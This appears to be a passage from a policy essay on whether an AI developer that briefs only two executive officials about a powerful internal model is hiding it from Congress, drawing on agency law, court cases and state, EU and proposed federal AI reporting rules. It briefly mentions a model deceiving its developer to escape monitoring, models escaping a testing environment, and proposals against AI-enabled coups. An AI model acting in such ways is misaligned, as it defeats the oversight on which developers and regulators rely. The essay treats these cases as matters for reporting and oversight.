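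## Whether "hiding from the government" is the right description

Suppose the two officials decide to wait until June to tell Congress about the research model, and a newspaper reports this in April. Company A will probably answer that it told the government in January. A senator who heard nothing will accuse the company of hiding the model from the government. The company and the senator mean different people by "the government". American courts have often had to decide when one official's knowledge counts as the state's, and their answer depends on why the question matters in the case.

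### An agent's knowledge

An organisation can know things only through people, so the law of agency has a rule for when a person's knowledge counts as the organisation's. This body of law covers cases where one person, the agent, acts for another person or body, the principal. The American Law Institute sets out the rule in section 5.03 of its Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. If an agent knows a fact that matters to her duties, the law treats the principal as knowing it too. Lawyers call this imputing the agent's knowledge to the principal.

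*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003), by the law professor responsible for drafting that Restatement, gives the example of an art collector who sends an agent to buy land for a museum. The agent learns that someone else has a claim on the land and doesn't tell her. The collector still takes the land subject to that claim, as if she had known. DeMott accepts that this is a fiction, but the rule stops people from escaping responsibility by using agents who keep bad news from them.

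A powerful AI model is relevant to the duties of both officials Company A told, so a judge might treat the United States as having known about it since January. That could decide a contract dispute. If the NSA bought a weaker model in March and later complained that Company A had concealed the stronger one, the company could point out that the agency's director knew.

But section 5.03 covers only "a principal's legal relations with a third party", in this case the United States and Company A, so briefing the NSA director would not count as briefing a senator. DeMott also notes that courts generally impute knowledge from agent to principal, not from principal to agent, so the president's knowledge would not count as a CAISI evaluator's. If an agent learned something under a duty of confidentiality to someone other than the principal, American courts generally do not impute that knowledge to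 the principal. Company A might therefore weaken its own case if it made the chief of staff promise to tell nobody.

Section 5.04 makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction updated in August 2026, describes the exception as narrow because the agent generally has to abandon the principal's interests completely. In DeMott's example, the collector still bears the consequences if her land agent keeps quiet for fear of losing his commission, since she chose to pay him that way, but not if the seller bribes him to keep quiet.

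A chief of staff who stays silent to protect the president's agenda is like the agent worried about his commission. If Company A promised him a well-paid job in return for his silence, he would be more like the agent who took the bribe, and a court could refuse to treat the United States as having known.

The law still protects people who deal in good faith with a disloyal agent. Judge McKeown (2015), in *In re ChinaCast Education Corporation Securities Litigation*, considered a chief executive who had allegedly moved $120 million of his company's money to accounts he and his allies controlled, while assuring investors that the company was healthy. The company argued that his knowledge should not be attributed to it because he was stealing from it. The appeals court let the investors' lawsuit continue because they had trusted the person the company chose to speak for it. An AI company that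 had bought an official's silence could not claim the same protection, because it would not have acted in good faith.

### Prosecutors, police and contractors

In a criminal case, the state must give the defence evidence that helps the accused. The Supreme Court considered in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) what happens if the police have such evidence and the prosecutor does not. Justice Souter wrote that the prosecutor is still responsible for the failure to disclose it, because she has a duty to find out what others working for the government on the case know.

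Suppose FBI agents use Company A's model to identify a hacker, and they know that the model has already wrongly identified two innocent people. The prosecutor would have to find this out and, if it could affect the verdict, tell the defence. But if only the chief of staff knew about the errors and he had nothing to do with the case, the defendant would have a much weaker argument that the prosecutor should have disclosed them. Courts look beyond the prosecutor's own knowledge to make the trial fair, and that doesn't require counting what every federal employee knows.

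The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, and lets a private person sue on its behalf. In *United States ex rel. Hagood v. Sonoma County Water Agency*, an Army lawyer alleged that a California water agency had obtained a contract using cost figures that senior Army officials knew were false. A trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning in part that it was hard to see how the government could have lost money through statements its own officials knew were false. Judge Noonan (1991) reversed the dismissal, writing that officials' knowledge is "not in itself a defense", although it may help show that the contractor did not knowingly submit anything false.

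A contractor has a better defence if officials told it what to do. Navy officials wanted two ponds dredged, but their price list had no entries for dredging, so they told the contractor to use the excavation prices. A losing bidder sued. Judge Cudahy (1999), in *United States ex rel. Durcholz v. FKW Inc*, declined to hold the contractor liable for "following the government's explicit directions".

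Between these cases, much depends on who in government knew and how much. *“Government Knowledge Inference” Under the False Claims Act*, by Berger Montague, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, quotes an appeals court that treated the government's knowledge as one factor in the contractor's favour, not a complete defence. The whistleblower advocacy group TAF (2017) argued that this knowledge should count only if the contractor disclosed everything relevant and the responsible official knew about the conduct. LexBlog (2018) describes a case where an appeals court overturned a $663 million verdict and focused more on what the government actually knew than on what the company had disclosed to it.

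Suppose Company A sells the NSA a $40 million service and falsely certifies that it uses the company's most capable model. If the NSA director knew about the stronger model and approved the wording, the company would have a good defence. If he knew about the model but never discussed the wording, a jury would have to weigh his knowledge with the other evidence. If the buyer were the Department of Energy instead, the NSA director's knowledge would help the company much less, because the people paying didn't know about the stronger model.

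Several officials may also each know a little without any of them knowing enough. The chief of staff might know that the model exists, the NSA might know its hacking score, and CAISI might know the results for a weaker version. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) describes a ruling that the government could not prove a company's guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge" from different employees. That case was about a company, but the same reasoning makes it doubtful that the state "knows" what no single official could explain.

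### What an official's word is worth

In 1945 some Idaho wheat growers told the local agent of a federal crop insurer that they were reseeding most of their crop on land already sown with winter wheat. They did not know that the insurer's published regulations excluded such wheat. After drought destroyed the crop, the insurer refused to pay for the reseeded land. The Supreme Court ruled against the growers in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947), even though they had told the agent about the reseeding. The Court wrote that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government takes the risk that the official is exceeding his authority.

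The Supreme Court took a similar view of wrong advice about benefits in *OPM v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond asked a federal employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, relied on the answer and lost some of the pension. The Court refused to make the government pay him, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when a statute authorises it. Otherwise, executive officials could commit public money against the wishes of Congress by giving bad advice.

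If the chief of staff tells Company A that its January briefing satisfies every duty to inform the government, the company must still file the quarterly summaries that California requires. If the NSA director promises the company $500 million next year, no court will order payment unless Congress has provided the money. Both officials are sincere, but neither can exercise powers that belong to others.

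Estoppel is the legal doctrine that holds someone to a statement on which another person has relied. The Supreme Court noted in *Richmond* that it had reversed the lower court every time it reviewed a finding of estoppel against the government, but it declined to rule estoppel out. In criminal cases, judges have been more generous to people who relied on official advice. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after its members told them they had the right to refuse. A reassuring letter might therefore help keep Company A's executives out of prison, but it would not necessarily protect the company from its customers' lawsuits, which is why the telephone companies needed immunity from Congress in 2008.

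### Who speaks for the state

These rules determine who wins a lawsuit. The senator's complaint is about who should have known, and people with different views of the state disagree about that.

One view is that the president speaks for the country in security matters. Its supporters usually cite *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. A company charged with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia argued that Congress had given the president too much power. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. Justice George Sutherland's opinion called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations and stressed that he has confidential sources of information.

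Supporters of unitary executive theory add that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to control everyone else in the executive branch. If they are right, the president can decide whether CAISI learns what the NSA knows, and Company A would have gone to the right place, provided the chief of staff told the president.

But unitary executive theory is about who runs the executive branch, and it does not put Congress under the president. Sutherland's remarks also went beyond what the case required, because Congress had authorised the ban. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court wrote that *Curtiss-Wright* had not freed the president from Congress's lawmaking power in foreign affairs. Company A's model is also only partly a matter of foreign affairs. A program that could replace half the country's programmers raises questions about taxes, schools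 and unemployment pay, and no one thinks the president alone speaks for the state on those.

The rival view is that power is shared, so Congress must be able to act. During the Korean War President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In a separate opinion that became the most influential in the case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does and weakest when he acts against its will. When Congress has said nothing, Jackson wrote, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where its inaction may in practice leave him more room to act.

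Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. When Congress did nothing, he could at least argue that it had known and chosen not to stop him. The president could not argue this if he built a secret programme around Company A's model, because Congress would not know about it and its silence could not fairly be counted as consent.

*Youngstown* limits presidents, though, and does not require a company to disclose anything. Company A could also reply that Congress could have passed a law requiring reports on unreleased models. But few legislators would have seen the need without knowing how much of a company's research such a model might do.

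The political scientist Graham Allison doubted that it makes sense to treat a government as one person. In his 1969 study of the Cuban missile crisis, he described government decisions as the outcome of bargaining between officials whose views depend largely on the offices they hold. On October 4, 1962, officials agreed to send a spy plane over western Cuba, where the Soviet missiles turned out to be. The CIA and the Air Force then argued over whose pilot should fly it, and the flight took place on October 14.

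Allison's model fits the Army and the FBI keeping VENONA from the CIA, and the rival offices of 2026. If he is right, Company A's choice of whom to tell influences what the government will do. The NSA might see the AI model as a way into foreign networks, while the Treasury might see it as a threat to banks. But Allison's model describes how officials behave and doesn't cover who is entitled to know. Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that presidents choose most of the officials who do the bargaining, and that blaming the bureaucracy lets elected leaders escape responsibility. The president can dismiss both officials Company A told, so he should answer for what they do with the information.

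### Officials who join in the hiding

A believer in democracy might say that the state belongs to the public and that every official is the public's agent. On this view, officials can also help hide information from the public. This describes the unpublished review of 2026 better than "companies hiding from the government" does, because the White House withheld the rules.

Two Justice Department opinions from 2026 would make this kind of secrecy easier. Gibson Dunn's *DOJ's Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026) describes an August opinion that the president can claim executive privilege over confidential communications with private advisers about his official decisions. According to Political Wire's *Justice Department Extends Executive Privilege Shield* (2026), the privilege also covers private citizens' communications with the president's direct advisers. Semafor's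 *Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and others did not respond to requests for comment.

Company A still could not claim the privilege for itself. But if it had advised the chief of staff on what the president should do about its model, the White House might try to stop it from disclosing that conversation to a committee. The opinion gives the executive branch's view, and a court could reject it. The opinion also concerns communications, so it should not cover test results the company produced for its own use. A committee might therefore learn what the model can do without learning who in the White House knew.

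In the other opinion, from April, the Justice Department declared the law that makes presidential records public property unconstitutional. According to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026), a federal judge found in May that the law was probably valid and ordered most White House staff to comply with it. If the Justice Department eventually won, the chief of staff could perhaps destroy his notes of the January meeting without the public ever reading them.

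### Hiding, delegation, collusion or capture

Company A's critics and defenders could describe the January briefing in at least four ways, and evidence could confirm or refute each description.

| Description | Facts that would make it correct |
|---|---|
| Hiding | Company A acts to stop Congress from finding out, for example by giving a committee a misleading answer |
| Delegation | Congress knows that companies brief the executive in private, has chosen to leave such matters to it, and can change its mind |
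| Collusion | The company and the officials agree to keep others uninformed |
| Capture | The company's influence leads officials to put its interests before the public's again and again |

Whether a company is hiding a model from Congress depends on what it intended. A company that tells the NSA director about the model because it fears theft, and has not thought about Congress, is not hiding it. But if a company's lawyers wrote that a Senate briefing should wait because it would lead to strict rules, the company is hiding the model from Congress, even if it told the executive branch everything.

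Delegation requires consent, and people cannot consent to something they have not heard of. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent who would otherwise be disloyal can rely on the principal's consent only if he acted in good faith and disclosed the important facts, unless the principal already knew them or had indicated that she did not want to know. Congress could meet this standard by passing a law that left reports on unreleased models to the NSA. The party leaders of 1944 gave something closer to consent than anyone in Congress has given Company A, but they did so on behalf of more than 500 colleagues who didn't know what they were funding.

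Collusion is hard to prove. In the Navy ponds case, witnesses testified that a contracting specialist misdescribed a bid to his superiors while the contractor's manager sat in the room and did not correct him. Cudahy wrote that silence alone could not show an agreement, since the manager might not have been listening or might have seen his own chance to profit. Likewise, Company A and the chief of staff could each have their own reasons for keeping quiet. A message asking the chief of staff not to mention the model to the Senate, and his reply agreeing, would be much better evidence.

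A single meeting cannot show regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use the term only for regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Evidence of capture would have to come from the NSA's decisions over a year or two. The charge would become plausible if the agency relied on Company A's engineers to assess Company A's model and opposed every rule the company disliked, but it would be hard to sustain if the agency tested the model itself and sometimes ruled against the company.

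More than one description can be true, and they can become true at different times. Suppose a company briefs only two executive officials about a model in January, as a sensible precaution against theft. If the company and the officials agree in February to keep the briefing from the committee drafting an AI bill, they are colluding. If the committee's chair then asks about unreleased models and the company gives a misleading answer, the company is also hiding the model and may be committing a crime. The description "it told two executive officials and not Congress" is accurate from the start and requires no guess about motives.

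### Parliaments and one-party states

The senator's complaint is persuasive largely because of the American separation of powers. A British prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, which can remove the government by a vote of no confidence. If a company told the prime minister, "delegation" would therefore be a more accurate description than it is in Washington.

Members of Parliament can still know very little. In January 1947 Clement Attlee and a small group of ministers decided, without consulting the full cabinet, to build a British atomic bomb. Parliament learned of it only in May 1948, from a brief answer to a question. Governments of both main parties later kept Chevaline, a roughly £1 billion upgrade to Britain's submarine missiles, from Parliament until 1980. The majority could have removed any of these governments over the secret, but didn't know about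 it. In a coalition, a company that tells only the prime minister may also leave out ministers from a party whose votes keep the government in office.

In a one-party state such as China, the ruling party directs the ministries, the legislature and the courts. A Chinese developer that told the top party leaders would be informing the people who can decide for the whole state. The legislature might know nothing, but it would be unlikely to oppose those leaders anyway. The more important gap in knowledge in China is between local officials and the central leadership.

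On August 2, 2008, shortly before the Beijing Olympics, the Chinese dairy company Sanlu told the city government of Shijiazhuang that its baby milk contained melamine, an industrial chemical. The city did not report the problem to the provincial government until September 9, after New Zealand, where one of Sanlu's largest shareholders was based, had raised it with the central government. Contaminated milk from Sanlu and other companies made about 300,000 children ill and killed at least six.

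Sanlu could say it had told the government, even though Beijing could say the city had hidden the problem from it. A Chinese AI developer that told only its home city would be in much the same position. The city's leaders might keep the news to themselves because they feared blame or wanted the company's taxes and jobs. The party's leaders can punish such officials, as they did in Shijiazhuang, but Chinese parents, who had also heard nothing, could not vote anyone out of office.

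## Rules that would inform more than one recipient

A developer can choose which part of the government to tell only where no law specifies who must be told. California already has a law that does, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and bills in Congress would go further in some ways. But no law now in force, including California's, would require Company A to tell Congress about its January finding, and neither would the leading House bill.

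### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These confidential summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. Before the bill passed, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internal models from its public disclosure requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis.

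Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office. They have 15 days to do so, but must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone might soon die, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, but a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if it causes neither.

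California's legislators get much less than the emergency office does. From 2027, the office must send them and the governor a yearly report on incidents, with the figures combined and the companies' names removed. The office may forward an individual incident report to the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't have to. The yearly report does not cover the summaries on internal use, where Company A's model would most likely appear.

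SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and lawmakers dropped contractors from the bill. An engineer who only uses Company A's model all day would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 lets a protected employee go to "a federal authority" but does not specify whether that includes a congressional committee.

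New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that each report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

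Congress has not overridden any of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still advising California on how to carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules and recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

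### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to report to a body outside the United States, the European Commission. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks once the model's training passes a set amount of computing. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these incident reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers, demand information and restrict a model's sale in Europe.

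These duties mostly depend on a company putting a model on the European market. The act's introductory text suggests that they may not cover a model a company uses only for internal processes, unless the model is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. Company A could argue that a research model is internal, and the AI Office could reply that it helps build everything the company sells. Even if the AI Office won, it would not have to tell Congress.

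### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to this official. The bill's list of incidents is broader than California's because stealing a model's files or losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt.

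Every three months, large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, unless both agreed on another schedule. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both kinds of report, and could then sue a developer that broke the rules. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization would see unredacted records and judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including those for internal models. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

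The bill exempts the assessor's reports and supporting material from FOIA. A requester could still ask for incident reports, which have no exemption of their own, but the department could withhold confidential business information. The redacted copies would be public anyway, so the exemption's main effect is to prevent a judge in a FOIA case from checking whether a company removed too much. That decision would stay with the Under Secretary, who could review a redaction if the Attorney General or a participating state objected.

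Congress would learn the most in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the House and Senate commerce and judiciary committees would receive the order and the reasons for it within three days. Such a suspension would also become the only lawful way to restrict a model on those grounds, so officials could not cite that risk to issue another export-control order like June's against Anthropic and leave Congress to ask what had happened.

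Outside an emergency, Congress would get a yearly report, starting in January 2028, that combines incidents and doesn't name companies. That fits poorly with what one of the bill's sponsors, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said she wanted. After OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment, she said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Under her bill, the Under Secretary would have known about it within three days, but the first required report to Congress would have come more than 17 months later and would not have named OpenAI.

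One provision covers secret sales to an agency. A company that supplied a new model to the NSA under a confidentiality agreement could postpone its public report on the model, but would have to give the report to the Under Secretary by the time the NSA got the model. A second department would then know about the model, but CAISI might not, because, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the bill never mentions CAISI.

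The bill would stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the bill's override has no end date. If it passed, California's emergency office would probably stop receiving reports, and the state would have to rely on its attorney general opting in.

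The FRONTIER Act may not pass soon. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August one of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists nothing after the bill's introduction and referral to committee on July 23.

### Who would know by March

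Suppose Company A makes its finding on January 15 and is large enough that every duty in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act applies to it. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has been law long enough for the company to have an assessor.

The finding that a model does most of a company's research might not belong in a risk summary. Both texts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Doing research doesn't meet that definition. A careful company would still assess whether a model with that much access to its servers could evade control, but its summary could say that the risk was low and leave out how much research the model did.

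A company's filing schedule also affects when California's emergency office receives the summary. If Company A files at the end of each quarter, the office receives it on March 31, but if the company last filed on January 10, the next summary isn't due until April 10.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would get a similar summary on a similar timetable, and participating attorneys general could see it. The assessor would probably know more, and sooner. If it read the research records on February 10 and decided on February 20 that safeguards it had approved for a weaker model were no longer adequate, it would have to tell the Under Secretary by February 27. The company would have to publish only the regular reports, not this extra one.

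| Recipient | What it knows by March 31 under SB 53 | What it knows by March 31 under the FRONTIER Act | What it could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House chief of staff and NSA director | What Company A told them in January | The same | Advise the president, plan, ask for access |
| California's emergency office | Perhaps a summary of the risks | Probably nothing | Ask questions |
| Commerce Under Secretary | Nothing | A risk summary, and perhaps the assessor's warning | Order another assessment, advise the Commerce Secretary to suspend the model |
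| State attorneys general | Probably nothing | The same reports, if they opted in | Sue if the company broke the rules |
| Licensed assessor | Does not exist | Probably the finding itself | Recommend changes, refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary |
| Congress | Nothing | Nothing, unless there is an emergency order | Hold hearings, subpoena records, legislate |
| The public | Nothing | Perhaps a redacted report, if a regular one falls due | Ask questions, vote |

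SB 53 would add at most one office to the two officials Company A chose. The FRONTIER Act would add several recipients, some with real powers, but a prosecutor in Ohio could still learn about the model before any senator. Congress could close much of this gap by requiring the Under Secretary to send the internal-use summaries to the same four committees that receive emergency orders. It would also have to require companies to report a model's measured abilities, such as the share of research tasks it completes, whether or not they consider those abilities dangerous.

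Neither text would require summaries from a company that lived on investors' money and sold nothing. SB 53 requires them only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act only from those with more than $50 million over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A company without sales might also be the most likely to keep its best model to itself.

### Employees who could tell Congress

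A company's own staff could tell Congress what these reports leave out, but they need protection from dismissal. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. This criticism is slightly overstated, because anyone could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects more precisely that an employee could use this channel and then lose her job. The earlier draft would have protected workers across the industry.

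A separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who go to Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with members of both parties. It covers disclosures to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement, and any member or committee of Congress. A worker fired for such a disclosure could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court, which could order her employer to reinstate her and pay double her lost wages.

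To be protected, Company A's engineer would have to report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. She could tell a senator that the model's files were poorly secured. If she reported only that the model now did most of the research, a court might decide that this was not a danger, and she would have no protection. A rule written to address selective disclosure would protect her for giving Congress accurate information about a model's existence and abilities, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

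### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress addressed a similar problem in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up a Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. The new Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work, and it later used the same words for the intelligence committees.

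Unlike most legislators in 1944, the committee had its own staff with access to secrets. It could also send bills to both chambers, which other joint committees could not do. Its members used what they knew. In 1949 its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb. In 1957 the committee held public hearings on radioactive fallout, which gave the public much of its first detailed evidence on the subject.

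The committee did not always ask for the information it was entitled to. In its early years, it chose not to find out how many bombs the country had. Over time it also came to champion the program it oversaw, and critics accused it of promoting nuclear power when it should have been questioning it. Other legislators tended to defer to the 18 members who knew the secrets. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several others.

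The Joint Committee kept its 18 members well informed but was less effective at informing Congress as a whole. An AI version could partly avoid this problem if its members served limited terms and had to publish an unclassified report each year. It would also need a legal right to information from private companies, because the old duty to inform the committee fell on government agencies.

### Assessors inside the companies

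Some developers already let outsiders watch their work. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

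If Company A had six METR staff with broad access, they might learn of the January finding in the same week as the chief of staff. The redactions would determine whether anyone else did. Even a brief mention of the model would make the secret shallow, but Company A could object that even this revealed a business secret. If its assessors had a narrower scope, such as testing defences against hackers, they might never see the research records.

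These assessors can investigate and publish, but they can't subpoena a document or stop a model. The companies let them in voluntarily and could end their access. A law could make that access permanent and let assessors speak to congressional committees without the company's permission, discussing classified matters only in closed sessions.

### Other proposals

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities with several independent groups, and also give more than one group access to the capabilities themselves. It recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Company A, for example, could let a few cleared congressional experts use the research model at the same time as the NSA, so that they could check what the company told officials. Each extra point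 of access would give thieves another target, but the experts could work on the company's premises without receiving a copy of the model.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Such a wait would help outsiders only if someone told them when it began, so Congress would gain nothing from it if a company told only the executive. If Company A started a 90-day wait on January 15 and told Congress the same day, committees would have until April 15 to ask questions before the company used the model to build its successor.

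Anthropic had earlier circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous release harder than it is today.

Federal proposals also differ on whether state offices would remain recipients. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on November 19, would set minimum federal rules and let states go further, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). California's emergency office does not answer to the president, so keeping state reporting would make it harder for one friendly administration to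 control all the information.

| Rule or measure | Who learns | What | When | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | California's emergency office | Risks from internal use, serious incidents | Every three months, and within 15 days of an incident | Pass on incident reports, while the attorney general seeks fines |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's financial regulator | Serious incidents, including in internal use | Within 72 hours | Write rules, seek penalties |
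| EU AI Act, in force | The European Commission's AI Office | Powerful models on the European market, serious incidents | Within two weeks for a new model | Demand information, fine, restrict sales |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Commerce Under Secretary, participating attorneys general | Internal risks, incidents, assessors' findings | From 72 hours to six months | Investigate, sue, suspend a model through the Commerce Secretary |
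| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Regulators or any member of Congress | Violations, security weaknesses and dangers | When an employee comes forward | Investigate, hold hearings |
| Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | A joint committee of 18 legislators | The nuclear program's activities | Continuously | Write bills, hold hearings |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Much of what employees can see | Continuously | Publish, subject to narrow redactions |
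| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations | Whatever the agreed scope covers | During their work | Publish, subject to redactions and requested delays |

### Leaks, cost, politics and unread reports

More recipients mean more leaks, and some leaks involved the Joint Committee. While arguing for tighter secrecy on television in November 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson, a committee member, revealed that American scientists were working on a "superbomb". In 1953, on an overnight train, the physicist John Wheeler lost several pages about the hydrogen bomb that the committee's staff had sent him to check. But the most damaging known leaks of the period came from people inside the weapons project, such as Klaus Fuchs. A legislator can also plan a hearing without technical details like the ones Wheeler lost.

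Companies object to reporting the same event to several offices under different deadlines. An incident in early 2027 could require a report to New York in three days and to California in 15, while engineers were still trying to contain it. Legislators can reduce the work by letting one report satisfy several laws. New York's office can already accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk. Outside assessors cost more, but the FRONTIER Act requires licensed ones only for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. An assessor costing $20 million a year would add 0.6% to $10 billion of spending over that period.

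A party could also use a confidential report to embarrass the president or punish a company that had supported its opponents. Giving both parties' leaders the same document on the same day would stop either party from controlling it, and the Joint Committee's limit on each party's seats served a similar purpose. Politics would still affect the decision about what to do next. But a president's staff can also use private information for political ends, and if only they have it, no one else can notice when they do.

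The objection about unread reports is harder to answer. Six developers filing every three months would produce 24 summaries a year, which a small office could read, but each could be so general that the office would learn little from it. The incentives that keep Company A quiet would also affect how it wrote a compulsory report. It would help more if each company filled in a short form, rather than a longer essay, stating what share of its research its strongest internal model does and which officials have heard about it. An assessor could check the answers, and a large change since the last form could trigger a briefing for Congress within days.
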